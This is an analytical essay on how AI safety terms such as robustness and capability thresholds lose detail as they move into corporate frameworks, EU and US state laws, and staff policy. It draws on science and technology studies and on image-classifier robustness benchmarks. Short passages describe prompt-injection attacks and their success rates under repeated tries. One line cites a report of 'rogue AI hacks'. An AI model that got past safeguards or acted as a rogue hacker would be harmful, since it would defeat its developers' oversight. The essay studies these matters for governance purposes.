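# What gets lost when technical AI safety concepts become corporate policy language

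## The concepts, the company documents and the laws that give them force

Technical AI safety is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how their makers can prevent it. Its researchers have defined terms such as robustness, alignment and dangerous capability. Companies that build or use AI have adopted these terms in their statements of principle, risk policies, compliance checklists and training slides. Some of these documents now have legal force. Since January 2026, a large AI developer that does not follow its own published safety framework can face a civil penalty in California.

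Robustness shows how much a term's meaning can change between technical research and company policy. In the definition most common in computer vision, a classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) is robust at a given picture if no sufficiently small change to the picture alters its answer. Formally, a classifier f is robust at input x within a limit ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars measure the size of the change. Researchers report the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under the worst change they can find within that limit. IBM lists robustness as a pillar of its AI ethics and explains it in one sentence, to the effect that AI involved in crucial decisions must be secure and robust.

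A complete technical claim specifies the system, the conditions, the comparison, the measure, the level, the uncertainty, and who must act when the level is reached. IBM's sentence specifies only the system, and only loosely. These omissions don't make it false, and nobody expects a principle to include test results, but two managers could both endorse it while disagreeing about what it obliges them to do. The research version is also incomplete, because papers on robustness seldom specify who must act on a bad result. A company policy can supply that.

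### Three terms

Beyond computer vision, robustness means how well a system keeps performing when inputs are disturbed, attacked or unlike its training data. Chatbots are usually attacked with text, as in a prompt injection, where an attacker gives the model input that gets round its safeguards. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence with advisers from 30 countries, found that the success rate developers report for such attacks had been falling, but that attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. That figure means little without the number of tries, since an attacker with a thousand would presumably do better.

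Broadly, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers, users or society intend. Researchers disagree on the exact meaning. Some call a system aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, while others require it to act on good or widely shared values. A system that carries out its operator's cruel instruction is aligned under the first definition but not the second.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The term refers to ability, so a model can have a dangerous capability even if it refuses every request to use it. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the most a model can do and compare that with what people can do without the model. Companies set a capability threshold, the level at which they promise stronger safeguards such as filters, monitoring or better protection of the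 model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### The documents, and who answers for them

A concept usually enters a company through its AI principles, which executives and policy staff write for customers, journalists, legislators and employees. A company that breaches them faces little beyond embarrassment. A consumer protection agency can pursue a company for a deceptive public promise, but a promise to be "robust" is hard to prove false.

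A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Safety researchers draft it with lawyers and policy staff, and its readers are governments, outside researchers and rival companies. Until recently, a breach led mainly to self-criticism. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of revisions to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it admitted there that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. The company lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Staff can also report suspected violations through an internal channel.

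Internal standards and controls sit below the framework. Security, engineering and compliance teams write them for staff and auditors. A control is a specific check that a company must carry out and be able to show to an auditor. For example, under controls that Anthropic planned in 2024, an employee who wanted access to its model weights would need a hardware authentication device, a stated justification and another employee's approval. A breach of a control is at least easy to recognise. It appears as an audit finding, and the company can lose a certificate or a contract as a result, though outsiders rarely learn of the breach.

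Developers publish a system card when they release a model, reporting on its tests, risks and safeguards. Researchers, customers and regulators read it. The card contains more reporting than promises, so its typical fault is a false or missing statement. System cards often keep the uncertainty that other documents drop. Nallagundla (2026), in *Layered Governance in AI Labs*, compared three of Anthropic's documents and singled out the company's admission in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

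A model specification describes in writing how a company wants its model to behave; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Researchers and policy staff write it for the public and for use in training the model. If the model behaves otherwise, no employee has necessarily broken a rule, and the remedy is more training. As Nallagundla notes, Anthropic prefers to cultivate "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", which leaves an outside checker with less to check against. More broadly, Nallagundla finds that Anthropic spreads the limits on the model's behaviour across all three documents, for different purposes.

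Staff training comes last. Compliance or personnel departments write it, often from the controls and seldom from the research. Employees who ignore it risk discipline. California law now dictates a small part of the content by requiring developers to tell staff who handle critical safety risks about their whistleblower rights.

Only a few companies have the whole set. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 with frontier safety frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. Banks, hospitals and retailers that buy access to a model may publish principles, write controls and train staff, but they have no frontier model to test and so little use for a capability threshold. Their policies govern employees and suppliers. The new laws affect them indirectly. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the law firm FRB expects the statute to affect most businesses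 through the checks they run on vendors. It would be unfair to judge a retailer's one-line commitment to robustness against a developer's threshold, though the same line in a developer's framework deserves closer scrutiny.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments remain voluntary, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. Their main effect was to make these frameworks standard documents, which legislators could then require.

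The European Union took a middle course. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a provider writes a framework, defines tiers of risk, decides which risks are acceptable, sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model and notifies the office of serious incidents. Signing is optional, but a provider that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

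The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, when it became able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early December, the Cyprus News Agency's Greek-language report *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI should expect EU investigations over incidents they had disclosed in the summer.

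California went furthest in legally binding companies to their own words. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and risks from the company's internal use of its models. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model it must publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

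SB 53 sets a level of harm but no capability threshold. Each company decides what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply, and the state penalises a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise commitment is easier to violate. The ban on misleading statements only partly offsets this, because it deters a company from overstating what it does but not from committing to little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the general approach of having companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims, on the grounds that companies hold much of the expertise and regulators lack evidence. It also lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

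Legislators narrowed the bill before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, and redefined some reportable incidents to count only if they result in harm. A year later, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake.

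New York copied much of California's wording, but where California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A regulator could accept a paragraph of general intentions under California's wording and reject it under New York's, though no court has ruled on either phrase. New York also lets a state office write further rules, and forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that registration opened in November, but the New York State Senate gives the act's effective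 date as January 1, 2027.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Companies that signed | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
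| Highest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |

A similar law takes effect in Illinois in 2027. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a proposal, the Assure Act, that would also extend California's rules to more companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

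### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has responded to these laws by keeping two documents, the Preparedness Framework from 2023 and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it added on May 28, 2026. According to the announcement, the older document "remains the foundation" for how the company defines and manages the most serious risks, while the new one applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations (OpenAI, 2026).

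OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. The company warns that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, "systemic" risk covers two statutory definitions, California's of catastrophic risk and the EU's of systemic risk. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the governance framework.

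Legal categories can also come before the science needed to measure them. The EU Code names harmful manipulation as a risk that providers must assess, and OpenAI accordingly gives it a heading alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The other three headings have tables of capability tiers. Harmful manipulation has no tiers so far, though a measure may follow. Its section has only a short statement that the company's approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

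OpenAI uses a third vocabulary for incidents. Its response teams work from an internal plan with definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", and only afterwards does the company analyse whether an event meets the legal criteria for a report. This seems sensible, since an engineer dealing with a misbehaving model should not have to interpret a statute first. But an event can therefore count as a safety incident inside the company without being one under California law.

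Keeping separate texts has a similar drawback. Researchers can revise the Preparedness Framework as their methods improve, without rewriting a legal filing each time. But OpenAI has designated the other document under SB 53, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not bind the company in the same way. The separation is incomplete, because the designated document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how OpenAI governs deployment, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both.

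## What science and technology studies say happens when a concept moves between groups

OpenAI's engineers and lawyers define a safety incident differently, but the company can still respond to incidents and report them. Science and technology studies examines how scientists and engineers work and how other people take up their results. Its best-known studies of such arrangements concern a zoology museum, a scallop fishery and a strip of Amazon forest. Scholars of organisations have also proposed reasons why a company might adopt a rule it does not fully follow, or prefer a vague one. These theories lead to different expectations about AI policy, and some of them conflict.

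### Cooperation without agreement

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, concluded that people could build a scientific collection together without agreeing on what it was for. They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, which Annie Alexander founded in 1908 and funded. Alexander wanted a record of Californian wildlife before development destroyed it. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection. The trappers who supplied some of the animals wanted money, and the university's administrators wanted prestige.

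The groups did need something to share, which Star and Griesemer call a boundary object. Several groups use it together, but each gives it its own more exact meaning. Star and Griesemer describe such objects as "weakly structured in common use" and "strongly structured in individual-site use". California was one example. The amateur collectors' maps of the state showed campsites, trails and places to collect. The biologists drew the same outline and filled it with shaded "life zones", an ecological classification. Each group could work from its own map while agreeing on where the state ended. Other examples are a collection that anyone can borrow from, a standard form, and a general concept such as species, which describes no single animal exactly.

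Grinnell combined this looseness about purposes with strict rules about method. Collectors had to record the habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook and bring the animal in intact. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", which broke the skull. Amateurs could follow the rules without knowing evolutionary theory, and professionals could then use the specimens. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without its label is "just dead meat". Similarly, the word "robust" in a company's principles is of little use to an engineer unless someone has recorded the model, the attacks and the test.

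Star returned to the concept in a 2010 essay, *This Is Not a Boundary Object*, complaining that most people who borrowed it had taken only the part about flexible interpretation. The original concept also included the practical needs and working arrangements that the object serves, and the movement back and forth between its loose version and its exact ones. A word that people merely understand differently therefore does not qualify as a boundary object. Star also warned that the concept is not useful at every scale.

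In a policy, it is easy to overlook the movement between a general promise and the specific controls meant to fulfill it. Suppose a safety framework promises strong protection for a model's weights, and security engineers implement this with hardware keys and an approval rule. Later a test shows that the keys are inadequate, and the policy staff rewrite the promise. "Protection" is a boundary object here because people keep carrying results between the promise and the controls. If the engineers never saw the framework again, or nobody had an exact version of the term, "protection" would be closer to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word that unites people because it has no settled content. If this theory is right, a company's loose public wording should have more exact local versions behind it, and the two should affect each other. Repeated failures to find either the local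 versions or this mutual effect would count against the theory.

Such failures would be hard to establish from public documents. Star and Griesemer acknowledge a similar limit in their own study, which covers the director and the sponsor much more fully than the collectors, partly because the university's archives kept the administrators' records. Anyone who studies AI companies through their published policies will likewise learn more about policy staff than about the engineers who have to apply the text.

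### Translation and its beneficiaries

Star and Griesemer were revising an older theory in which one party does most of the shaping. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine researchers who tried to rebuild the scallop stock of St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, during the 1970s. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae attach to submerged collectors and grow there, safe from predators, and they hoped to do the same in France. To get support, they had to restate what fishermen and other scientists wanted in terms of their own project. Callon calls this translation, and it changes both the claim and the interests tied to it.

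The process Callon describes has four moments, which can overlap. In the first, problematisation, the researchers defined the problem so that everyone needed them. Fishermen who wanted a secure living and scientists who wanted to understand scallops all had to start by asking whether the French species anchors itself as the Japanese one does. In the second, interessement, the researchers tried to hold their allies in place and cut them off from competing influences. They used net bags to keep predators away from the larvae. They also held meetings with the fishermen's representatives and showed them graphs of the falling stock.

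Enrolment is the bargaining through which the parties accept their roles. Fewer larvae anchored than in Japan, and some collectors caught none, so somebody had to decide how many were enough to show that the larvae anchor. Scientific colleagues accepted the numbers on condition that the researchers credit earlier work. The last moment, mobilisation, took place at a conference in Brest in November 1974. The three researchers presented tables and curves, and spoke for all the scallops in the bay based on about a hundred larvae. They also spoke for the fishermen, although only a few delegates had agreed to anything.

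The alliance then broke down, which Callon describes with the phrase "translation becomes treason". In later years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen raided the protected area where the young scallops were growing.

A capability threshold raises the same question as the larvae did, because someone must decide how many successful test runs show that a model can help to make a weapon. Callon's account suggests that whoever decides will gain power, since everyone else must then use that party's definition. California has put AI developers in roughly this position by letting each set its own thresholds. A developer that let outside evaluators choose both the measure and the level, and accepted an unwelcome answer, would be a counterexample. The theory is otherwise hard to refute, because one can describe almost any outcome in its terms. Callon himself regarded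 his version of the scallop story as "no more, but no less valid, than any other".

### What disappears along the way

The French anthropologist Bruno Latour, Callon's collaborator on the theory of translation, gave a more favourable account of lost detail. In October 1991 he joined a botanist, a geographer and two soil scientists near Boa Vista, in the Brazilian Amazon, who wanted to know whether the forest was advancing on the savanna or retreating. The botanist had marked out the site with numbered tags. The team dug holes, took soil from set depths and matched each lump to a shade in a book of standard colours, reducing its colour to a code such as 10YR3/2. They recorded the codes in a notebook, then used them to draw a diagram and write a report.

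At each step the scientists left behind most of what they had, eventually including the soil itself, but gained something they could compare, calculate with and send to Paris. Latour called the loss reduction and the gain amplification. The diagram showed a cross-section of the ground, which nobody could see by standing on it, and helped the team to suspect that earthworms were preparing the savanna's soil for the forest. All this depends on readers being able to trace the report back to the diagram, the notebook, the sample and the numbered tree. Latour argued that if this chain breaks at any point, it stops carrying truth.

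An AI safety concept can pass through a similar translation chain, such as from a research paper to a law, a company principle, a control and a training slide. On Latour's account, a one-line slide is no worse than the code 10YR3/2 as long as an employee can trace it back to the test. OpenAI's governance framework refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, which keeps at least one link in the chain. A policy's brevity is therefore weak evidence that anything has been lost. However, traceability would matter less than Latour thought if employees who could look up a rule's source misapplied the rule as often as those who could not.

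Some omissions do more damage than others. *Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) compared papers in the journal *Science* with short articles about the same research in a popular magazine from the same publisher. One biologist had described a flesh-eating tropical bee that had lost its pollen-carrying structures. The magazine called it "the only species that cannot carry pollen" and dropped the biologist's "appear to" and "suggesting". Another paper, on the unusually low genetic variation of cheetahs, listed four other mammals with low variation. The magazine left them out and wrote that such uniformity was usually found only in specially bred laboratory mice.

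Her most serious example concerns two psychologists who reported in 1980 that a search for mathematically gifted children had found far more boys than girls. They favoured the explanation that boys had greater ability but conceded that their data fitted "numerous alternative hypotheses". *Newsweek* printed the favoured explanation as their conclusion. It also featured a striking result from a group of only 22 pupils that the psychologists had set aside when they reported their most extreme scores.

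Fahnestock attributes the change to purpose. A scientist defends a finding against experts who may attack it, while a magazine writer celebrates the finding and expects no attack. She also draws on classical rhetoric to argue that a general audience soon moves from asking whether something is true to asking whether it is good and what anyone should do about it. She chose her pairs of articles, so they show that qualifications disappear but not how often.

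Applied directly to AI, this work predicts that a claim will sound more certain in a company's principles than in the research behind it. But company lawyers, unlike magazine writers, expect their wording to be challenged. They may well keep or add qualifications that limit the company's obligations, such as "where appropriate", while leaving out the sample size and the strength of the attack tested. A count of hedging words would miss this, because added caution about the company's duties could offset lost caution about its evidence. The prediction would be wrong if documents for the public kept test conditions and margins of error about as often as documents for specialists.

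### Why a company adopts the words

Organisations often adopt procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper, whether or not they improve the work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) made this argument about modern organisations in general in *Institutionalized Organizations*, and their examples included safety and pollution programmes. Such procedures bring legitimacy and help an organisation survive, but following them to the letter can get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore let daily practice diverge from formal policy, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations avoid close inspection and rely on what the paper calls "a logic of confidence and good faith", and none of this requires anyone to lie.

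If this theory is right, frontier safety frameworks should spread when governments and customers come to expect them, even before anyone has shown that they work. The frameworks spread rapidly in 2025, the year of the EU Code and California's SB 53. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models became more capable and companies responded to the risk. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of what companies do in practice. If a company's staff repeatedly delayed launches because of its framework when no outsider was watching, the policy would not be decoupled from practice, but only interviews or observation could show this. The published text could not, because its wording may be equally loose whether the policy is decoupled or is a working boundary object. With a working boundary object, someone inside the company keeps an exact version and uses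 it.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies shape the laws they obey. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers must do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as what the law required. Judges gradually began to accept these measures as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they reduced discrimination. By the same logic, the first frameworks that developers publish will largely settle what counts in California as describing how a company "approaches" a risk. A court or regulator rejecting the industry's usual practice would be good evidence against this prediction. That may be more likely in New York, where the wording is stricter.

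The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organisations can benefit from deliberate vagueness. A broad goal lets people with different views work towards it, which Eisenberg called unified diversity, and lets an organisation change its methods without disowning its past statements. It also lets managers deny that they meant anything in particular. If Eisenberg is right, we would expect AI companies to keep broad principles for years while changing the controls under them. His argument would look weak if teams with a vague principle made less consistent decisions than teams with a precise one and adapted no faster. Eisenberg and Star agree that a loose word can help people cooperate, but only Star requires exact versions to go with it.

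### The seven parts of a technical claim

These studies also suggest what to look for in a text. Grinnell's labels recorded what the collector had caught and under what conditions. The magazine's cheetah story lost a comparison, and its bee story lost the biologist's uncertainty. The dispute over scallops was about a measure, the number of anchored larvae, and the level that would count as proof. The last question in the rhetorical sequence that Fahnestock describes is what action to take and whose job it is. Together these make up the seven parts of a complete technical claim. None of these scholars proposed this list, which was compiled for the comparisons that follow, and someone else might reasonably divide a claim differently.

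One sentence can contain all seven, as in this invented example: "The head of security must delay model M if testers, given ten tries at each of 400 forbidden requests, get past the release version's safeguards on more than 5% of those requests (the margin of error is two points, and the previous model's rate was 12%)."

| Part | In the sentence | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The release version of model M | The result may come from a version with different safeguards |
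| Conditions | Ten tries at each of 400 forbidden requests | A company can improve its score by testing less hard |
| Comparison | 12% for the previous model | Nobody can tell whether M is an improvement |
| Measure | The share of requests on which testers succeed | Another team may count something else, such as user complaints |
| Level | 5% | Any score can pass |
| Uncertainty | Two percentage points | A narrow pass looks like a clear one |
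| Who must act | The head of security, by delaying the model | A bad result has no consequence |

The number of tries per request matters more than a non-specialist might guess. If each try had the same independent chance p of success, testers with n tries would succeed on a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the requests. A 5% success rate with ten tries would then rise to about 40% with a hundred, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true increase would probably be smaller. The margin of error matters too. With 400 requests, a measured rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 6%, and a careful policy would specify whether such a result passes.

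If the sentence were shortened to "our models resist misuse", it would keep almost none of this. Another document in the chain might still contain the missing parts, so their absence from one document is a reason to check the others before concluding that they are lost.

### The dispute over "AI safety" itself

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) argued that "AI safety" is itself a boundary object. California was then considering SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that month, aimed mainly to prevent mass casualties and very large financial damage. By contrast, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with harms from the normal use of a system, including discrimination. A model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other. Yet Wang found both kinds of concern in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, where "safety"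 seemed to cover civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the training of models by foreign actors.

The term easily meets the requirement of flexible interpretation, but its role in working arrangements is less clear. The executive order gave tasks to government agencies, but Wang interprets the text and does not follow officials as they carried out those tasks. He also gives no example of a group that worked out an exact version of safety and brought the result back to the others. Given Star's warning about scale, the name of a whole field may also be too large for the concept to apply. Wang's claim is plausible but unproven. An incident report form or a capability threshold seems a better candidate, because several groups have to fill it in or act on it.

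Some of Wang's evidence fits Callon's theory better. He objects that terms such as "catastrophic risk" serve particular commercial and political interests and close off a wider debate. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, challenged that framing at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. She asked whether the threat of explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner was not "existential" for the woman threatened. If everybody else must now accept or contest one group's statement of the problem, "AI safety" is more like the question of whether scallops anchor than like the map of California.

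To say that a concept has lost its meaning assumes that it had a settled one, but in *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus even among researchers about which topics belong to the field. They quote an influential 2016 paper that focuses on "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, which on its face leaves out deliberate misuse. The US AI Safety Institute referred to the risks of "advanced AI", which leaves out harm from simple systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish the concept researchers would state from the one that guides their behaviour. Many would say that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI, yet treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have and choose the broadest, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent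 or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take the original meaning of "safety" from safety science. They argue that, compared with this meaning, "safety" in AI has expanded to cover new kinds of problem, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and less severe ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They see both benefits and drawbacks in this expansion and do not judge whether it is progress. Their baseline is open to dispute, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and Wang traces the concern with existential risk to early cybernetics, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines might come to dominate people. On Wang's account, existential risk was a concern from near the start, so a company that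 uses "safety" mainly for catastrophes has not necessarily stretched the word.

The objection holds against any claim that companies have corrupted the true meaning of AI safety, but it is much weaker against a comparison between one paper and one policy. Researchers who test a model's robustness to attack specify a threat model, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If a policy relies on such a test, a reader doesn't need to settle what "safety" means to check whether the policy keeps those conditions.

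The result depends on comparing the policy with a suitable paper. Research that the policy cites, or whose measure it uses, is a reasonable choice. The comparison is less reasonable when the company took the term from somewhere else. For example, OpenAI took its heading for harmful manipulation from the EU Code, so a difference between that heading and a psychologist's definition of manipulation would not show that OpenAI had lost anything.

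## Robustness: comparing research definitions with company principles and controls

Comparing a company's text with research on the same subject shows which conditions the company's writers kept and which they left out, but not why they left them out or whether the omissions changed any decisions at the company.

The research meaning of robustness, at least, is clear. Researchers publish robustness scores for hundreds of image classifiers under the same stated conditions, so readers can see exactly what the word meant before policy writers adopted it.

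### What researchers measure

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary classifier that gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right but 0% when an attacker can alter each picture by up to the limit ε.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which exposes the classifier to attacked pictures while it learns. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), wrote the goal as a contest between an attacker and the person training the model:

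min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the formula, the loss L measures how wrong the classifier f is about a picture x whose correct label is y. An attacker adds the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. E averages these worst cases over all the pictures, and training adjusts the parameters θ to make that average as small as possible. In the most common version, the size of δ is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture. Those values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift each one by at most eight steps, which people barely notice.

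A small increase in ε can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a widely used design, classified 60.59% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45.33% when the attacker could move each value by one step, and to 8.15% at five steps.

For a large network, researchers can seldom compute the worst possible δ, so they search for it with an attack. If the search fails, a harmful change may still exist, and a stronger attack may find it. Under RobustBench's standard attack, a classifier called MeanSparse classified 75.28% of images correctly. Another attack reduced this to 73.10%, which moves it from first to second on the leaderboard. RobustBench reports both figures, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) quotes only the higher one and calls the model the most robust of its kind. Evidently, one research text can omit a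 correction when it cites another, before any company is involved.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change within ε alters the answer on a given picture. For one classifier from 2020, RobustBench reports that the proof covers 32.24% of the test pictures and that the classifier gets 32.64% right under attack, so the true robust accuracy must lie between the two. Making the proof possible reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, of which the classifier gets only 44.73% right.

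To test robustness to distribution shift, researchers give a model pictures from a different source than its training data, such as another camera or a foggy day, and measure how far its accuracy falls. There is no attacker and no ε. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 adversarially trained classifiers against both attacks and distribution shift. The shifted pictures came from other collections or were altered by one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. The table shows the results for one classifier, which sorts small pictures into ten categories and now ranks fifth on RobustBench.

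| Test of the same classifier | Share it gets right |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures like those in its training data | 93.2% |
| The same pictures under a familiar kind of attack, ε = 8/255 | 70.7% |
| Shifted pictures, no attack | 76.0% |
| Shifted pictures under the familiar attack | 44.4% |
| Unshifted pictures under six unfamiliar attacks, on average | 35.8% |

"This classifier is robust" is neither true nor false until someone names a row and says what score is good enough.

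Comparisons between classifiers also depend on the conditions. When Li and colleagues ranked models by their results on shifted pictures and unfamiliar attacks, one rose from 70th place to third and another fell from 22nd to 57th. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), one design beat its rivals when pictures shifted slightly towards the style of a painting, but did worse than its rivals when the shift was large. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and reported a trade-off between robustness to attack and robustness to natural changes within the same architecture. An engineer told to make a classifier "more robust" may therefore have to decide which kind to give up.

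Research papers leave things out too. Bunzel complains that they rarely report how accurate the classifier would have been without adversarial training. A buyer who reads that a robust classifier gets 84% of unaltered pictures right can't tell whether the training lowered that figure by two points or ten. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture and found an average drop of between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the pictures and the type of attack.

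A high robustness score doesn't mean that a classifier categorizes images as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One might answer "lion" and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices at about chance level, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time. The researchers had designed the pictures to expose disagreement, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday photographs. But 17 other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, also agreed with people less often (67%) than people agreed with one another (81%). Reznik and colleagues write that adversarial training solves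 the problem of attacks "in a narrowly defined sense".

### From an ethics guideline to Article 15

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission listed "technical robustness and safety" among its requirements for trustworthy AI. It wanted developers to anticipate risks so that systems would reliably behave as intended and cause little unintended harm. The OECD's AI principles, from the same year, call for systems that are robust, secure and safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Both texts cover whole systems in use, a broader scope than a classifier's score on a set of test images, but neither specifies how to measure robustness or what level is required.

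A company that puts robustness and safety under one heading also risks letting good evidence of robustness hide the lack of any evidence of safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that people in AI mistake a model's reliability for safety, which is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them. For example, a car whose software recognises pedestrians in any weather can still be unsafe because its brakes respond late.

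The EU's AI Act builds on the expert group's work. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, including some used in hiring or education, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article sets no metrics or thresholds, as *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out, and the Act itself acknowledges that benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking.

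The wording softened during the legislative process. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes a draft under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults or inconsistencies. In the final text, which *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) quotes, they "shall be as resilient as possible". Taken literally, the draft required something no classifier on the leaderboard achieves. A company can comply with the final version, but that version does not specify who decides what was possible and which trade-offs were acceptable. A provider could argue that ten more points of robustness were possible only by reducing accuracy, which the same article also requires.

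The draft of Article 15 tied the appropriate level to the system's "intended purpose". The final version of the article omits those words, but the condition still applies because Article 8 of the final Act requires providers to take the intended purpose into account for all the requirements on high-risk systems. A comparison of only the two versions of Article 15 would miss this.

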